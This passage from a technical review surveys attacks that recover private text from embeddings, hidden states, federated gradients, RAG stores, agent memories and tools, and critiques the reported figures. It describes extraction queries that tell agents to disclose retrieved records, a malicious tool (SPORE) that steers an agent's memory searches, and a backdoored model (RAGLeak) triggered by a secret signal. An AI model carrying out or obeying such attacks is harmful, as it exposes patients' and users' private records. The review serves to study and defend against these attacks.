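Here y is the noisy vector and h(y) is the denoiser's output. The term div h(y) measures how much each output entry changes when the same input entry changes, so it penalises a denoiser that passes small random changes through. For example, if the denoiser returns y unchanged, the first term is 0 and div h(y) is d, so the formula gives dσ². This is about 0.077, the square of the noise's length of 0.28, which is the correct error for a denoiser that removes no noise.

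The attacker then trains a vec2text inverter on the cleaned vectors and fine-tunes the denoiser and inverter together so that the denoiser preserves the details most useful for recovering text. Finally, the attacker trains a corrector that also works with cleaned vectors. The table shows results for GTR, with σ = 0.01 and texts of up to 32 tokens.

| Attack | BLEU | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
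| Vec2text on clean vectors | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, tested on noisy ones | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Vec2text trained and tested on noisy vectors | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Denoising without joint fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Full denoising attack | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

BLEU rose from 0.19 to 0.49, which the paper reports as a 154% improvement. The attack recovered about two-thirds of the BLEU that vec2text had lost to the noise. On GTE, another embedding model, BLEU rose from 0.12 to 0.32, compared with 0.44 on clean vectors. On medical exam questions, a kind of text the attack had not been trained on, BLEU on GTR vectors rose from 0.17 to 0.49. On news articles it rose only from 0.05 to 0.08, but even clean vectors gave 0.10.

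Doubling the noise to σ = 0.02, without retraining the attack, lowered BLEU only to 0.40. An operator could add more noise, but search would eventually suffer. In the vec2text experiment, search failed completely at σ = 0.1, and the useful limit lies between 0.02 and 0.1.

An attacker might do even better if the service adds new noise to every reply. The attacker can then embed its own guess ten times and average the results, which reduces the noise in the difference from 0.39 to about 0.29. If the embedding model is public, the attacker can run it without any noise and could also train its denoiser on clean vectors. The noise in the stolen vector would remain, because the attacker has only one copy of it.

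*Denoising-Aware Inversion* also tested ZSinvert on noisy GTR vectors and found a token F1 of 15%, far below the 54% that the ZSinvert paper reported at the same noise level. One reason may be that the original attacker could query a noise-free model. With noisy replies, a search through hundreds of candidates tends to favour whichever one the noise happens to make look best. But 15% is well below even ZSinvert's original score at σ = 0.1, so this may not be the whole explanation. The two experiments also used different test texts.

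Enough noise of the right kind can still work as a defence. By Chen and colleagues' own figures, two methods of adding noise with a differential privacy guarantee worked against ALGEN, although they conclude that none of the defences they tested was effective. ALGEN's ROUGE-L on the protected vectors was between 11 and 13, about the same as the 12 it got from random vectors. At the weakest privacy setting, they report, the vectors remained almost as useful for classifying texts. It is unclear whether this defence would also work against an attacker who trains a denoiser.

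### Why hidden states reveal more

A language model has a hidden state for every token, so with a hidden dimension of 768, a text of 100 tokens produces 76,800 numbers. A sentence embedding may have only 768 for the whole text. Hidden states can leave a user's computer when two parties split a model between them. For example, a hospital might run the first few layers on its own machines and send the results to a company that runs the rest, hoping to keep its notes private.

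In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts almost never produce identical hidden states in the kind of left-to-right transformer used for most language models. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. The result wasn't obvious, because some operations inside a model can turn different inputs into the same output. If two texts had identical hidden states, an attacker couldn't tell from those states which text was the original.

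Their theorem concerns the hidden state of the last token. It states that, with probability 1, any two different texts give different last-token states, under these conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum text length are finite.
- The model's components are smooth in a strict mathematical sense (real-analytic). Common activation functions such as GELU qualify, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero.
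- The model's initial parameters are random draws from a continuous distribution, and training consists of a finite number of gradient steps.

In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the difference between the hidden states of two texts as a function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn parameters have zero probability of landing in. They rule out the first case by finding parameters that give the two texts different states. Since there are only finitely many pairs of texts, the result holds for all of them at once. They then show that gradient steps preserve this property.

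The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. It also guarantees no minimum distance between hidden states, so two different states could become identical after rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues checked for this with billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same state. This is strong evidence that different texts keep different states in ordinary use, though it doesn't cover heavily rounded models or every possible text.

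By this theorem, even one last-token vector identifies the whole text in principle. But an attacker can't find that text by trying every possibility, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. An attacker with a hidden state for every token can instead recover the text one token at a time.

SipIt, a method from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers text when the attacker has the model and the hidden states from one of its layers. Like DAGER, it builds the text from left to right. The attacker runs vocabulary entries through the model until one produces a state that matches the first hidden state, then keeps that token fixed and looks for the second token in the same way.

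This takes at most 50,000 tests per token, or five million for a text of 100 tokens. SipIt usually needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. In experiments on GPT-2, it recovered every prompt exactly. Extra texts in a batch do not make its test less reliable, because SipIt compares each candidate with the actual hidden state, while DAGER can only check whether a candidate vector fits the space spanned by a gradient.

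Noise gives less protection here as well. If the correct candidate's hidden state is at least 1 away from every other candidate's, noise of length 0.28 would still leave the correct candidate closest, and an attacker who chooses the nearest one would recover the right token. To prevent this reliably, the noise has to be longer than half the distance between candidates, which may also interfere with the layers that still have to process the hidden states.

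## Extracting retrieved documents and agent memories, 2024–2026

In attacks on RAG systems and agent memories, the system fetches the private text and the attacker only has to get the model to repeat it, whereas attacks on gradients and embeddings have to reconstruct the text. A repeated record can be exact, including details such as account numbers that embedding inversion often gets wrong. But each query exposes only the few records the system fetches for it, so extracting a whole store takes many queries that each fetch something new.

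### Steering the search and asking for the text

Zeng and colleagues built each query from two parts. The first resembles the records the attacker wants, for example by naming a disease, to steer the search toward them. The second is an instruction to the model to include the retrieved text in its answer. The attacker needs both, since a model can't repeat a record that the search did not retrieve, and an ordinary answer may use a record without quoting it.

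They tested this on 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors and on 500,000 Enron emails. The system fetched two records per query. In one test, the attacker had no particular target and steered the search with random text from the web. Across 250 such queries, the system fetched 331 different medical conversations, and GPT-3.5 reproduced 106 different excerpts, counting only copied runs of at least 20 tokens. On the emails, the system fetched 452 records and the model reproduced 122 excerpts according to the paper's table, or 112 according to its text.

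The attack reached only about 0.05% of the store, even if every medical excerpt came from a different conversation. But an attacker looking for something specific doesn't need the rest. GPT-3.5 leaked 148 conversations about particular diseases in response to 250 queries that named them.

The wording of the request for disclosure also affects how much leaks. In a similar test on Llama-2-7B, 250 queries with no such request still leaked 42 of the targeted medical conversations, because the model sometimes copied records into its normal answers. A short, clear request raised this to 105, but a longer one leaked only 58. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a long request makes the queries more alike, so they fetch fewer different records. That can explain only a little of the drop here, since the number of records fetched only fell from 449 to 438. The wording seems to have mainly affected whether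 the model copied the records.

### What makes a model copy its input

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, measured how faithfully different models copy retrieved text. They filled a store with 1,165 Wikipedia articles written after November 2023, which the models were unlikely to have been trained on, and searched it using 230 old questions unrelated to the articles.

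Llama-2's chat models averaged a ROUGE-L score of 80 out of 100 at 7 billion parameters, 84 at 13 billion and 90 at 70 billion. Qwen1.5-72B reached 99, which is almost perfect copying. Qi and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. This holds within the Llama-2 family, but the model family also matters, since SOLAR, with 10.7 billion parameters, scored only 46.

The clearest cause was instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what users ask. It raised ROUGE-L by an average of 66 points across four models. This makes the leak hard to remove through training, because a model that follows instructions well will also tend to follow an instruction to copy.

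Longer retrieved passages leaked more text, and a few long passages leaked more than many short ones of the same total length. Qi and colleagues think models can keep copying one coherent text more easily than they can jump between fragments. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that fetching up to four records per query instead of one did not greatly increase leakage, because the models tended to copy part of only one record.

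In early 2024, Qi and colleagues also attacked 25 GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, whose makers had uploaded files to them. All 25 leaked text from those files, 17 on the first query and the other 8 on the second. A query yielded about 750 words on average. The 100% success rate counts any leak as a success, even if most of the text stayed hidden.

### How much of a store has leaked

Scores for a single text don't show how many other records remain hidden, so researchers also measure coverage, here the share of the store that the attacker has recovered. Qi and colleagues calculate it by length:

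coverage = total length of the different passages recovered / length of the whole store

With 100 queries, researchers recovered 41.7% of a 77,000-word Harry Potter book from one GPT and 3.2% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection from another. The Wikipedia attack recovered more text, about 51,000 words compared with about 32,000 from the book. At 750 words per query, 100 queries could return at most about 75,000 words, which is nearly all of the book but less than 5% of the Wikipedia collection. Coverage percentages are therefore hard to interpret without the size of the store and the number of queries.

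Other researchers count records instead of words. In a store of 200 clinical notes, an attack that copies 20 word for word has 10% coverage and perfect fidelity. An attack that returns loose summaries of 150 notes has low fidelity but 75% coverage, if the researchers count a summary as a recovered note. The second attack affects many more people, but the first is worse for the 20 patients it exposes.

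The percentages reported in different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different stores, budgets and rules for what counts as recovered. To address this, *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) runs attacks ranging from simple random queries to adaptive ones under the same settings.

### Using recovered text to choose the next query

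A fixed list of queries tends to fetch the same records repeatedly. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), which attacks stores that hold more than text, notes that such a list also can't adapt to what the attacker finds. Later attacks therefore use each answer to decide where to search next.

RAG-Thief, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, exploits the way RAG systems cut documents into chunks. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the attacker gives each recovered chunk to a small language model, which writes what might come before and after it. The attacker bases the next queries on these guesses, which can be wrong as long as they are similar enough to the neighbouring chunks for the search to retrieve those chunks. The attacker can then work outwards through a document from a single chunk.

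Continuing a document doesn't help the attacker find unrelated ones. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the store, and uses relevance scores to move the search away from parts that have already leaked. The IKEA attack chooses new concepts that are close enough to the store's subject to fetch something, but far enough from earlier queries to avoid repeats. *ALDEN* (2026) estimates how the store's contents are distributed to choose its queries. It reports better results than earlier attacks, but needs a separate GPU run for every query.

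Gao and colleagues later compared several of these methods on 200 medical conversations, adapting each one to work through a malicious tool. RAG-Thief recovered 30.0%, IKEA recovered 12.5%, and a method that prepared its steering phrases in advance recovered 3.0%. On 200 records of personal conversations, the figures were 15.5%, 6.0% and 7.0%, so using earlier answers did not always help. The 30.0% figure is uncertain because they report elsewhere in the paper that all the older attacks stayed below 10% on the medical data, however many records the agent fetched at a time.

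### Agents that store their users' past queries

In 2025, *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* introduced MEXTRA, an attack on agents that use past queries as worked examples. The usual RAG extraction query fails on these agents for two reasons. The model's input also contains long descriptions of tools and databases, so a general request may produce a summary of those instead of the past queries. Some agents also don't answer in text; a shopping agent, for example, may only be able to search and click.

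A MEXTRA query specifies which part of the input the attacker wants and tells the agent to return it through one of its normal outputs, such as the result of a program or an action on a web page. Without the instruction about output, the attack recovered 6 stored queries from the shopping agent instead of 26.

The researchers tested two agents running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing code, and RAP shops online. Each had 200 past queries in its memory. In the main test, the attacker knew only what each agent was for and had a language model write 30 differently worded queries.

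| | EHRAgent | RAP |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | Edit distance | Cosine similarity of embeddings |
| Records fetched per query | 4 | 3 |
| Different records fetched | 55 | 27 |
| Past queries recovered | 50 (25%) | 26 (13%) |
| Recovered after swapping the similarity measures | 20 (10%) | 46 (23%) |
| Recovered from a memory of 50 | 31 (62%) | 18 (36%) |
| Recovered from a memory of 500 | 59 (12%) | 34 (7%) |

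Both agents disclosed nearly everything they fetched, so the attack was limited mainly by how many different records its queries could reach. EHRAgent could have fetched up to 120 different records in 30 queries, but many of the records it fetched were repeats. The researchers allowed up to three attempts with each query, so the number of interactions may have been higher than 30.

The similarity measure made a large difference to how many different records the queries fetched. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so rewording a query can be enough to fetch different records. Cosine similarity depends on meaning, so 30 versions of the same request tend to fetch the same records. An attacker who has worked out which measure the agent uses can adapt by varying the length of the queries for edit distance or their subject for cosine similarity.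 With 50 queries to RAP under cosine similarity, varying the subject raised the number of different records fetched from 35 to 84. The number disclosed rose less, partly because the added subjects seem to have weakened the request for disclosure.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* concludes that a larger memory carries a higher risk. More stored queries leak in total, but each one is less likely to leak. On EHRAgent, making the memory ten times larger nearly doubled the number of queries recovered but cut the share recovered from 62% to 12%. Fetching more records per query let the attack recover more from both EHRAgent and RAP, although RAP often failed to return all the records when it fetched four or more.

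An attacker may also mistake other text for private records. In one published example, EHRAgent returned seven questions, but three were fixed examples from its instructions. The attacker could probably identify these because the same three would keep appearing.

### Separate memories, and a tool that receives them

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude now give each user a separate memory, from which MEXTRA could recover only the attacker's own past queries. But Mem0, which supplies memory systems for agents, keeps different users' records in the same database and separates them by filtering every search by user, according to Gao and colleagues. Its protection therefore depends on applying that filter correctly each time.

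In July 2026, Gao and colleagues showed that a malicious tool can get around this separation with an attack called SPORE. The information flows as follows:

1. The rightful user asks for something that requires the tool, and the agent calls it.
2. The tool's reply becomes the agent's next input, which the agent also uses to search the user's long-term memory.
3. The agent includes the records it finds in its next call to the tool, and the tool's provider keeps them.

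If users log in to the tool, its provider may also be able to link the records to their identities.

SPORE solves two problems that make older attacks inefficient in this position. The first is that when every tool reply has to both influence the agent and steer the search, the repeated instructions make the searches resemble one another. SPORE relies on the agent's short-term memory to preserve the influence, so later replies only have to steer the search. It aims each new search at memories far from those already recovered. The second problem is that the tool can act only when a user triggers it, and then only for a few calls. SPORE's influence can persist in the agent's memory, so the extraction resumes when the user asks about something else.

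Gao and colleagues built a test agent on GPT-5-mini, gave it a memory of 200 records, and had it fetch three at a time. The table shows the percentage of records that the tool received.

| Opportunities for the attacker | Medical conversations | Personal conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 user queries that call the tool ("unlimited" triggers) | 80.0% | 57.5% |
| 1 query that calls the tool, then others in the same session | 14.0% | 5.0% |
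| 20 such queries, each followed by others in the same session | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| 1 query that calls the tool, then 200 others in new sessions | 76.5% | 69.0% |

The 80.0% is close to a best case because there were as many triggers as records, and each trigger allowed several searches. The 47.0% involved more than 20 interactions because the user kept asking about other things after each trigger. The last row is more worrying because the user called the tool only once. However, the 200 later queries were about a topic that helped the agent retrieve the influence stored in its memory. With less similar queries, the tool received 42.0% of the medical records.

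All four results assume that the user's agent already includes the malicious tool, that the agent searches long-term memory automatically after every reply from a tool, and that nothing restricts which records it may send to which tool. An agent that searched its memory only at the user's request would not give the tool this control. A user might also well notice that something was wrong, since the agent properly answered only 61.5% of the user's queries in the test with 200 triggers.

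Gao and colleagues also tested SPORE against their own agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, with Mem0 as the memory. They recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the records. They report that most of these results exceed 50%, but only three of the six do. Even at the lowest rate, a tool received about 59 of 200 private records.

### Data behind an agent's tools

Agents also use tools to look things up in document collections, databases and search indexes. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of these sources an ordinary user could copy. Their attacker sees only the agent's final answers and knows roughly what the target tool does.

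Extracting records through an agent is harder than attacking a RAG system directly, because the agent may choose a different tool or reduce a detailed question to a few search words. If it turns several descriptions of symptoms into "headache", for example, they will all fetch the same records. To get the agent to choose the target tool, the ToolSiphon attack asks about things that distinguish that tool from similar ones. To keep the searches from becoming too general, it uses specific details from earlier answers, such as names and identifiers, in new questions, because the agent is more likely to keep these in its search. The questions look like normal requests for information and don't ask the agent to disclose its sources.

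Zang and colleagues tested the attack on six sources of 200 records each, with 200 queries per source. On average, it covered 74.3% of the records, and the text it recovered had a ROUGE-L of 83.2%. When the attacker had no descriptions of the agent's other tools, coverage fell to 66.3% and ROUGE-L to 76.7%.

The results for one source, a collection of medical conversations, show how coverage and fidelity can diverge.

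| Queries | Coverage | Average ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the right tool only | 28% | 81% |
| Reusing earlier details only | 63% | 31% |
| Full attack | 82% | 87% |
| 200 medical exam questions, no attack | 41% | 22% |

Targeting the right tool produced accurate copies of a few records. Reusing earlier details reached many more records but mixed in material from other tools, which made the copies less accurate on average. The exam questions are a useful baseline because they show that normal use can draw on a large part of a small source without reproducing much of its wording, though even 1,000 questions covered only 53% of the source.

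Zang and colleagues combine coverage and fidelity in one score:

score = 2 · ΣQ / (N + M)

N is the number of records in the source, M is the number the attacker returns, and Q is the quality of each matched pair, from 0 to 1. If an attack returns perfect copies of 100 records from a source of 200, its score is 2 · 100 / 300, or 0.67. If it also returns 100 invented records, the score falls to 0.5. ToolSiphon averaged 0.76 with descriptions of the other tools and 0.70 without them.

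The attack can't recover records that the user isn't allowed to see, so for many sources the main harm is the bulk copying of a collection that someone paid to build, rather than a breach of privacy. The attack threatens privacy when a tool gives every user access to everyone's records. Zang and colleagues found that 56.2% of 4,626 tools had no permissions of their own, although this doesn't show how many of those tools hold private data. Coverage began to fall when they increased the source to 700 and 1,000 records without allowing more queries, so the results for 200 records probably overstate how much of a large database 200 queries could recover.

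### A model supplied by the attacker

The attacks described so far depend on getting an ordinary model to output private text. In *RAGLeak*, published in October 2026, Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies the model, for instance through a site where developers share models. The attacker has trained it to behave normally until a query contains a secret signal. It then returns the retrieved documents in a disguised form that the attacker can turn back into text.

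The attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's documents or search system, but the victim must adopt the model and let the attacker query it. The disguise is meant to defeat filters that compare answers with the stored documents. Such a filter stopped every leak from a comparable model that copied documents openly, but had no effect on RAGLeak. The hidden behaviour also mostly persisted after the researchers fine-tuned the models further on clean data, as a victim might before using them.

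Across three small models, the attack succeeded on 91% to 100% of medical queries, 58% to 73% of email queries and 86% to 88% of code queries. Success meant a ROUGE-L above 0.5, a threshold that many ordinary answers about code also pass. The recovered emails averaged a ROUGE-L of only 0.63 to 0.68, so the attack often got a substantial part of their wording wrong.

These percentages measure how often a query leaked the documents fetched for it, not how much of the store the attacker recovered. Even at 100%, one query yields at most three documents, and the attacker still has to find queries that fetch new ones. The attacker doesn't control the search, so limits on which documents each user can retrieve should still apply, but Chen and colleagues did not test the attack against them.

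## Recovering text from combined and noisy gradients, 2026

DAGER's span test accepts a token only if its vector lies almost exactly in the space spanned by the gradient. Text therefore seemed safe from DAGER if the gradient combined more tokens than the model's hidden dimension, which makes the test accept the whole vocabulary, or if noise was added to the gradient. Four attacks from 2026 weaken these protections, but none of the papers shows one that overcomes both at once.

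### Choosing the sentences that explain a sum

In March, Li and Li presented SOMP, an attack by an honest-but-curious server. The gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients that its texts would produce separately. If the server can draw up a list of plausible sentences, it can therefore look for the few whose gradients add up to the one it received. SOMP does this in three stages:

1. It ranks the vocabulary. An attention layer has several parts, called heads, that work in parallel, and each head has its own slice of the gradient. SOMP prefers tokens whose vectors fit the slices of many heads. It keeps the best 960 tokens for a single text and the best 3,200 for batches of 16 or more.
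2. It builds sentences from these tokens with beam search, guided by the second layer's gradient and by how fluent the model finds each sentence.
3. It computes the gradient of every candidate sentence and selects the ones that best explain the observed gradient.

The third stage selects one sentence at a time:

next choice = the candidate i with the largest |gᵢ · r| / ‖gᵢ‖

Here gᵢ is the gradient of candidate i, and r is the part of the observed gradient that the sentences chosen so far don't account for. After each choice, SOMP recalculates the weights of all the chosen sentences and subtracts their weighted gradients from the observed gradient to get a new r. It stops when it has chosen as many sentences as the batch contains, or when r is close to zero.

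Suppose a batch holds the notes "patient has fever" and "child has cough", and their gradients add up to (3, 1, 0). The search has also proposed a third note that nobody wrote.

| Candidate | Gradient | Fit with the sum | Fit after the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient has fever | (3, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 0 |
| child has cough | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| patient has cough | (3, 0, 3) | 2.1 | 0 |

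At first, the invented note fits better than the second true note, but only because it resembles "patient has fever". After SOMP subtracts the gradient of "patient has fever", the invented note no longer fits at all.

The server doesn't know the texts' labels, so SOMP uses the same made-up label for every candidate. With only two possible labels, this should do little harm, because a wrong label reverses the direction of a candidate's gradient and changes its length, and the selection rule ignores both.

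Li and Li tested SOMP on film reviews of up to 512 tokens. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, SOMP and DAGER both had ROUGE-1 scores above 99 out of 100 for single reviews. With eight reviews per batch, SOMP scored 88.4 and DAGER 69.3. With 16, they scored 76.4 and 31.6, but it is unclear on which measure. The main table labels these scores ROUGE-L, while the appendix labels that table's scores for smaller batches ROUGE-2. Removing the final selection stage reduced SOMP's accuracy the most.

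It's also unclear how far these batches exceeded DAGER's limit, because Li and Li don't report how many tokens each batch contained. On the smallest GPT-2, DAGER still scored 68.2 with eight reviews. If the reviews averaged 200 tokens, a batch of eight would have about twice as many tokens as the model has dimensions, and DAGER should have recovered almost nothing. Many of the batches may therefore have been smaller than the 512-token cap suggests.

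### Gradient matching inside a smaller space

FedSpy-LLM, which Meerza and colleagues published in April, goes back to adjusting dummy embeddings until their gradient matches the client's. It uses the space from DAGER's test to narrow the search, by minimising:

gradient distance + γ · (distance of the dummy embeddings from the space spanned by the first attention layer's gradient)

The weight γ was 0.4 in most experiments. The search recovers tokens without a reliable order, so a second step arranges them from left to right. For each position, the attacker tries every remaining token, computes the gradient of the partial sentence, and keeps the token that brings this gradient closest in direction to the client's. This assumes that the gradients of later tokens don't strongly oppose those of earlier ones.

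FedSpy-LLM has its clearest advantage over DAGER on BERT, where DAGER has to search through complete sentences. With eight clinical notes per batch, FedSpy-LLM had a ROUGE-1 of 50.9, compared with 22.4 for DAGER. The table shows ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores out of 100 for GPT-2.

| Texts | Batch size | DAGER | FedSpy-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16 | 92.2 / 65.1 | 87.0 / 73.4 |
| Film reviews | 64 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 36.5 / 29.1 |
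| Film reviews | 128 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 11.9 |
| Clinical notes | 16 | 71.2 / 34.1 | 77.0 / 70.4 |
| Clinical notes | 64 | 1.9 / 0.0 | 18.4 / 16.0 |
| Clinical notes | 128 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 7.6 |

The clinical notes had up to 256 tokens each, so a batch of 128 could have 32,768 tokens, over 40 times GPT-2's hidden dimension. At that size the gradient's columns can span the entire space, and the second term of the formula no longer rules anything out. Any text the attack still recovers must come from matching the gradient or guessing common words. A ROUGE-1 of 20 on long notes could come mostly from guessing, and Meerza and colleagues give no baseline for comparison.

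Some of the figures also contradict each other. On short CoLA sentences, DAGER has perfect ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores but a ROUGE-L of 63.7, a combination that is practically impossible. In the main comparison, FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-1 on GPT-2 is 63.6 for batches of 32 CoLA sentences and 47.7 for batches of 64. A later table gives 91.2 and 86.3 for what appears to be the same test, which are exactly DAGER's scores in the main comparison. The general pattern in the results is probably more reliable than the size of any difference.

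The FedSpy-LLM paper gives entity scores, which measure the recovery of names and medical terms, for only three example texts. FedSpy-LLM scored 0.71 on a film review, 0.92 on a CoLA sentence and 0.68 on a clinical note, while DAGER scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.51. In the note, FedSpy-LLM recovered the baby's surname but broke up the word "sepsis", the suspected illness. The CoLA score is puzzling, because a word-perfect reconstruction of a sentence whose only name is "John" should score 1. The scores may be averages over more text than the paper shows.

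The attack also adds a penalty when used against parameter-efficient training such as LoRA, which leaves fewer directions in the gradient. With four CoLA sentences on Llama-2 7B, its ROUGE-1 fell from 96.6 under ordinary fine-tuning to 55.7 under LoRA with a rank of 32, while DAGER's fell from 100 to 48.7.

### Replacing a yes-or-no test with a distance

Noise breaks DAGER because it slightly tilts the space that the attacker reads from the gradient, so the vectors of the client's tokens lie just outside it. Suppose the correct token is now 0.02 from the space and the nearest wrong token is 0.5 from it. DAGER's first test accepts only distances below 0.00001, so it rejects both, even though the correct token is clearly closer.

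TIGER, which Kalikman and colleagues introduced in June, uses the distance itself. It adjusts a dummy embedding to minimise:

Σ distance(zₗ / ‖zₗ‖, Sₗ)², summed over the first 15 layers

Here zₗ is the hidden state that the dummy embedding produces at the input to layer l, and Sₗ is the space spanned by that layer's attention gradient. Dividing by the length ‖zₗ‖ prevents the search from reducing the distance to zero just by shrinking the vector. After the search, TIGER chooses the vocabulary entry whose embedding is closest in direction to the optimized dummy embedding. Using 15 layers helps because each one provides separate but noisy evidence about the same token.

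In a left-to-right model, TIGER recovers one token at a time and runs 500 searches from different starting points for each. The first tokens of all the texts in a batch fit equally well, so the search could keep finding the same one. To prevent this, TIGER penalises similarity to first tokens it has already found. For models such as BERT, it has to adjust the whole batch together, and it adds a second distance that is large if the guesses leave part of the gradient's space uncovered. Without this second distance, the attack often returned several copies of the same text.

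Kalikman and colleagues tested TIGER on Gemma-3-4B with 16-token passages from Wikipedia. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores out of 100.

| Passages in batch | Attack | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | TIGER | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
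| 2 | TIGER | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | TIGER | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | DAGER | 85.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | TIGER | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

According to the paper's introduction, TIGER achieves a ROUGE-1 above 70% up to σ = 0.001, but this is true only for a single passage. With two passages the score was 38.1, and with eight it was 19.4, which may be little better than guessing. In a separate test on similar batches of eight, using a different model, LAMP scored 18.5 without noise and 19.1 with it. Since noise didn't lower LAMP's score, the score probably came mostly from common words.

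The number of separate texts mattered more than the number of tokens. At σ = 0.00005, TIGER scored 91.2 on one 128-token passage but 39.7 on eight 16-token passages, which have the same total length. A hospital may therefore expose more by computing a noisy gradient from one long note than from several short ones.

TIGER is much less resistant to noise on models that read in both directions. On the 300-million-parameter EmbeddingGemma, it recovered text from batches of 16 passages with a ROUGE-1 of 60.3. The smallest amount of noise tested, σ = 0.00001, cut this to 22.3, about the same as LAMP. TIGER still works only when the number of tokens is smaller than the hidden dimension, because it uses the same space as DAGER.

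### Does the noise match a privacy budget?

The abstract describes TIGER's results as the first successful reconstructions in federated learning defended by differential privacy. But a formal privacy guarantee requires limiting how much each record can contribute to the gradient and adding noise in proportion to that limit. Kalikman and colleagues report neither a limit nor a privacy budget, so their noise (σ = 0.001) doesn't correspond to any particular level of protection.

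They instead chose the noise levels based on how the noise affected training. They fine-tuned Gemma on questions about invented facts and found that its accuracy hardly changed until σ exceeded 0.01. But they tested the attack only up to σ = 0.001. By their measurements, a client could add about ten times as much noise as they tested with little loss of accuracy, and it's unclear whether TIGER would recover anything at that level.

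Li and Li call their noise test exploratory and say it provides no formal guarantee. With GPT-2 and single film reviews, SOMP's ROUGE-1 score fell from 78.1 at σ = 0.00001 to 26.7 at 0.0001 and 9.6 at 0.0005. TIGER looks more robust, but the two tests used different models, and the same noise can hide more of a small gradient than of a large one.

Meerza and colleagues added noise of 0.00001 to BERT's gradients for batches of four film reviews. FedSpy-LLM's ROUGE-1 score fell from 77.2 to 71.5, and to 59.1 when they also clipped the gradients, which limits their size. Their table labels the clipping limit ε = 0.3, which is easy to mistake for a privacy budget because ε is the usual symbol for one.

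DAGER's result in this test is hard to believe. It scored 70.9 with noise, compared with 63.6 without noise in the paper's main comparison, and noise should not improve the attack. Kalikman and colleagues also report zero at the same σ, although they attacked a different model.

### A client that only watches

In November, Shrikanth and colleagues published an attack on the other protection, the amount of text in the gradient. The attacker is an ordinary client that follows the protocol. Unlike the tampering client of 2023, it doesn't need to know how the private sentences begin.

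The client first works out the average gradient of everyone else:

R = (n · G − G_own) / (n − 1)

Here G is the average gradient of all n clients, worked out from the change in the shared model, and G_own is the attacker's own gradient. What remains, R, is called the residual. The client then repeats four steps:

1. It lists the tokens that the other clients used.
2. It proposes sentences made from those tokens.
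3. It checks which of the proposed sentences really contributed to the residual.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the verified sentences and starts again with what is left.

It needs only one round of federated learning, because every repetition uses the same residual. It stops when a pass finds no new sentence.

The first step is to read the non-zero rows of the embedding gradient, as Melis and colleagues did in 2018. This works for any number of tokens but doesn't show which tokens belong together. The client therefore extracts a second value for each token from the first feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately.

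This depends on an unusual feature of the models tested, Pythia and GPT-J. In most transformers, the feed-forward layer comes after attention, so its input already mixes information from several tokens. In Pythia and GPT-J, the two work side by side, a design called parallel residual. In the first block, the feed-forward layer's internal values for "fever" are therefore the same wherever "fever" occurs, and the client can compute them from the model. The gradient of the layer's output weights is then:

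gradient = Σ dᵥ · aᵥᵀ, summed over every distinct token v

Here aᵥ is the known list of internal values for token v. The unknown dᵥ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first block's output, summed over all the places where v occurs. The client solves for every dᵥ at once.

This calculation has a single answer only if the number of distinct tokens doesn't exceed the width of the feed-forward layer, which is 3,072 in Pythia-160M. DAGER's limit is a quarter of that and counts every repeat of a token.

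### Proposing sentences

The client builds sentences with beam search, starting from every token on its list. Its score for a possible next token has two parts:

score = (match with the output gradient) + λ · (log-probability under the model)

The first part uses the gradient of the output matrix, which has a row for each token the model can predict. Reversing the sign of the row for "fever" gives the sum of the hidden states at all the places where "fever" came next, minus a background that all rows partly share. If the client has correctly rebuilt "patient has" and "fever" came next, running those words through the model gives exactly one of the hidden states in that sum. The more closely this hidden state's direction matches that of the reversed row, the more likely it is that "fever" comes next. Before comparing them, the client removes the strongest patterns the rows share, which would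 otherwise hide the match.

The second part favours fluent text but has a low weight. This attack relies mostly on the observed gradient, whereas FILM never compared its word order with the client's gradient. In the main test, the attack recovered 100 sentences with both parts, 48 without the fluency score and none without the gradient match.

### Checking a sentence by its scale

Most of the proposed sentences are wrong, so the client needs a reliable check. If a sentence was in the training data, its gradient must be present in the residual, multiplied by some scale β. This scale should be the same for every token in the sentence. For each token, the client estimates it as:

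β = (g · r) / ‖g‖²

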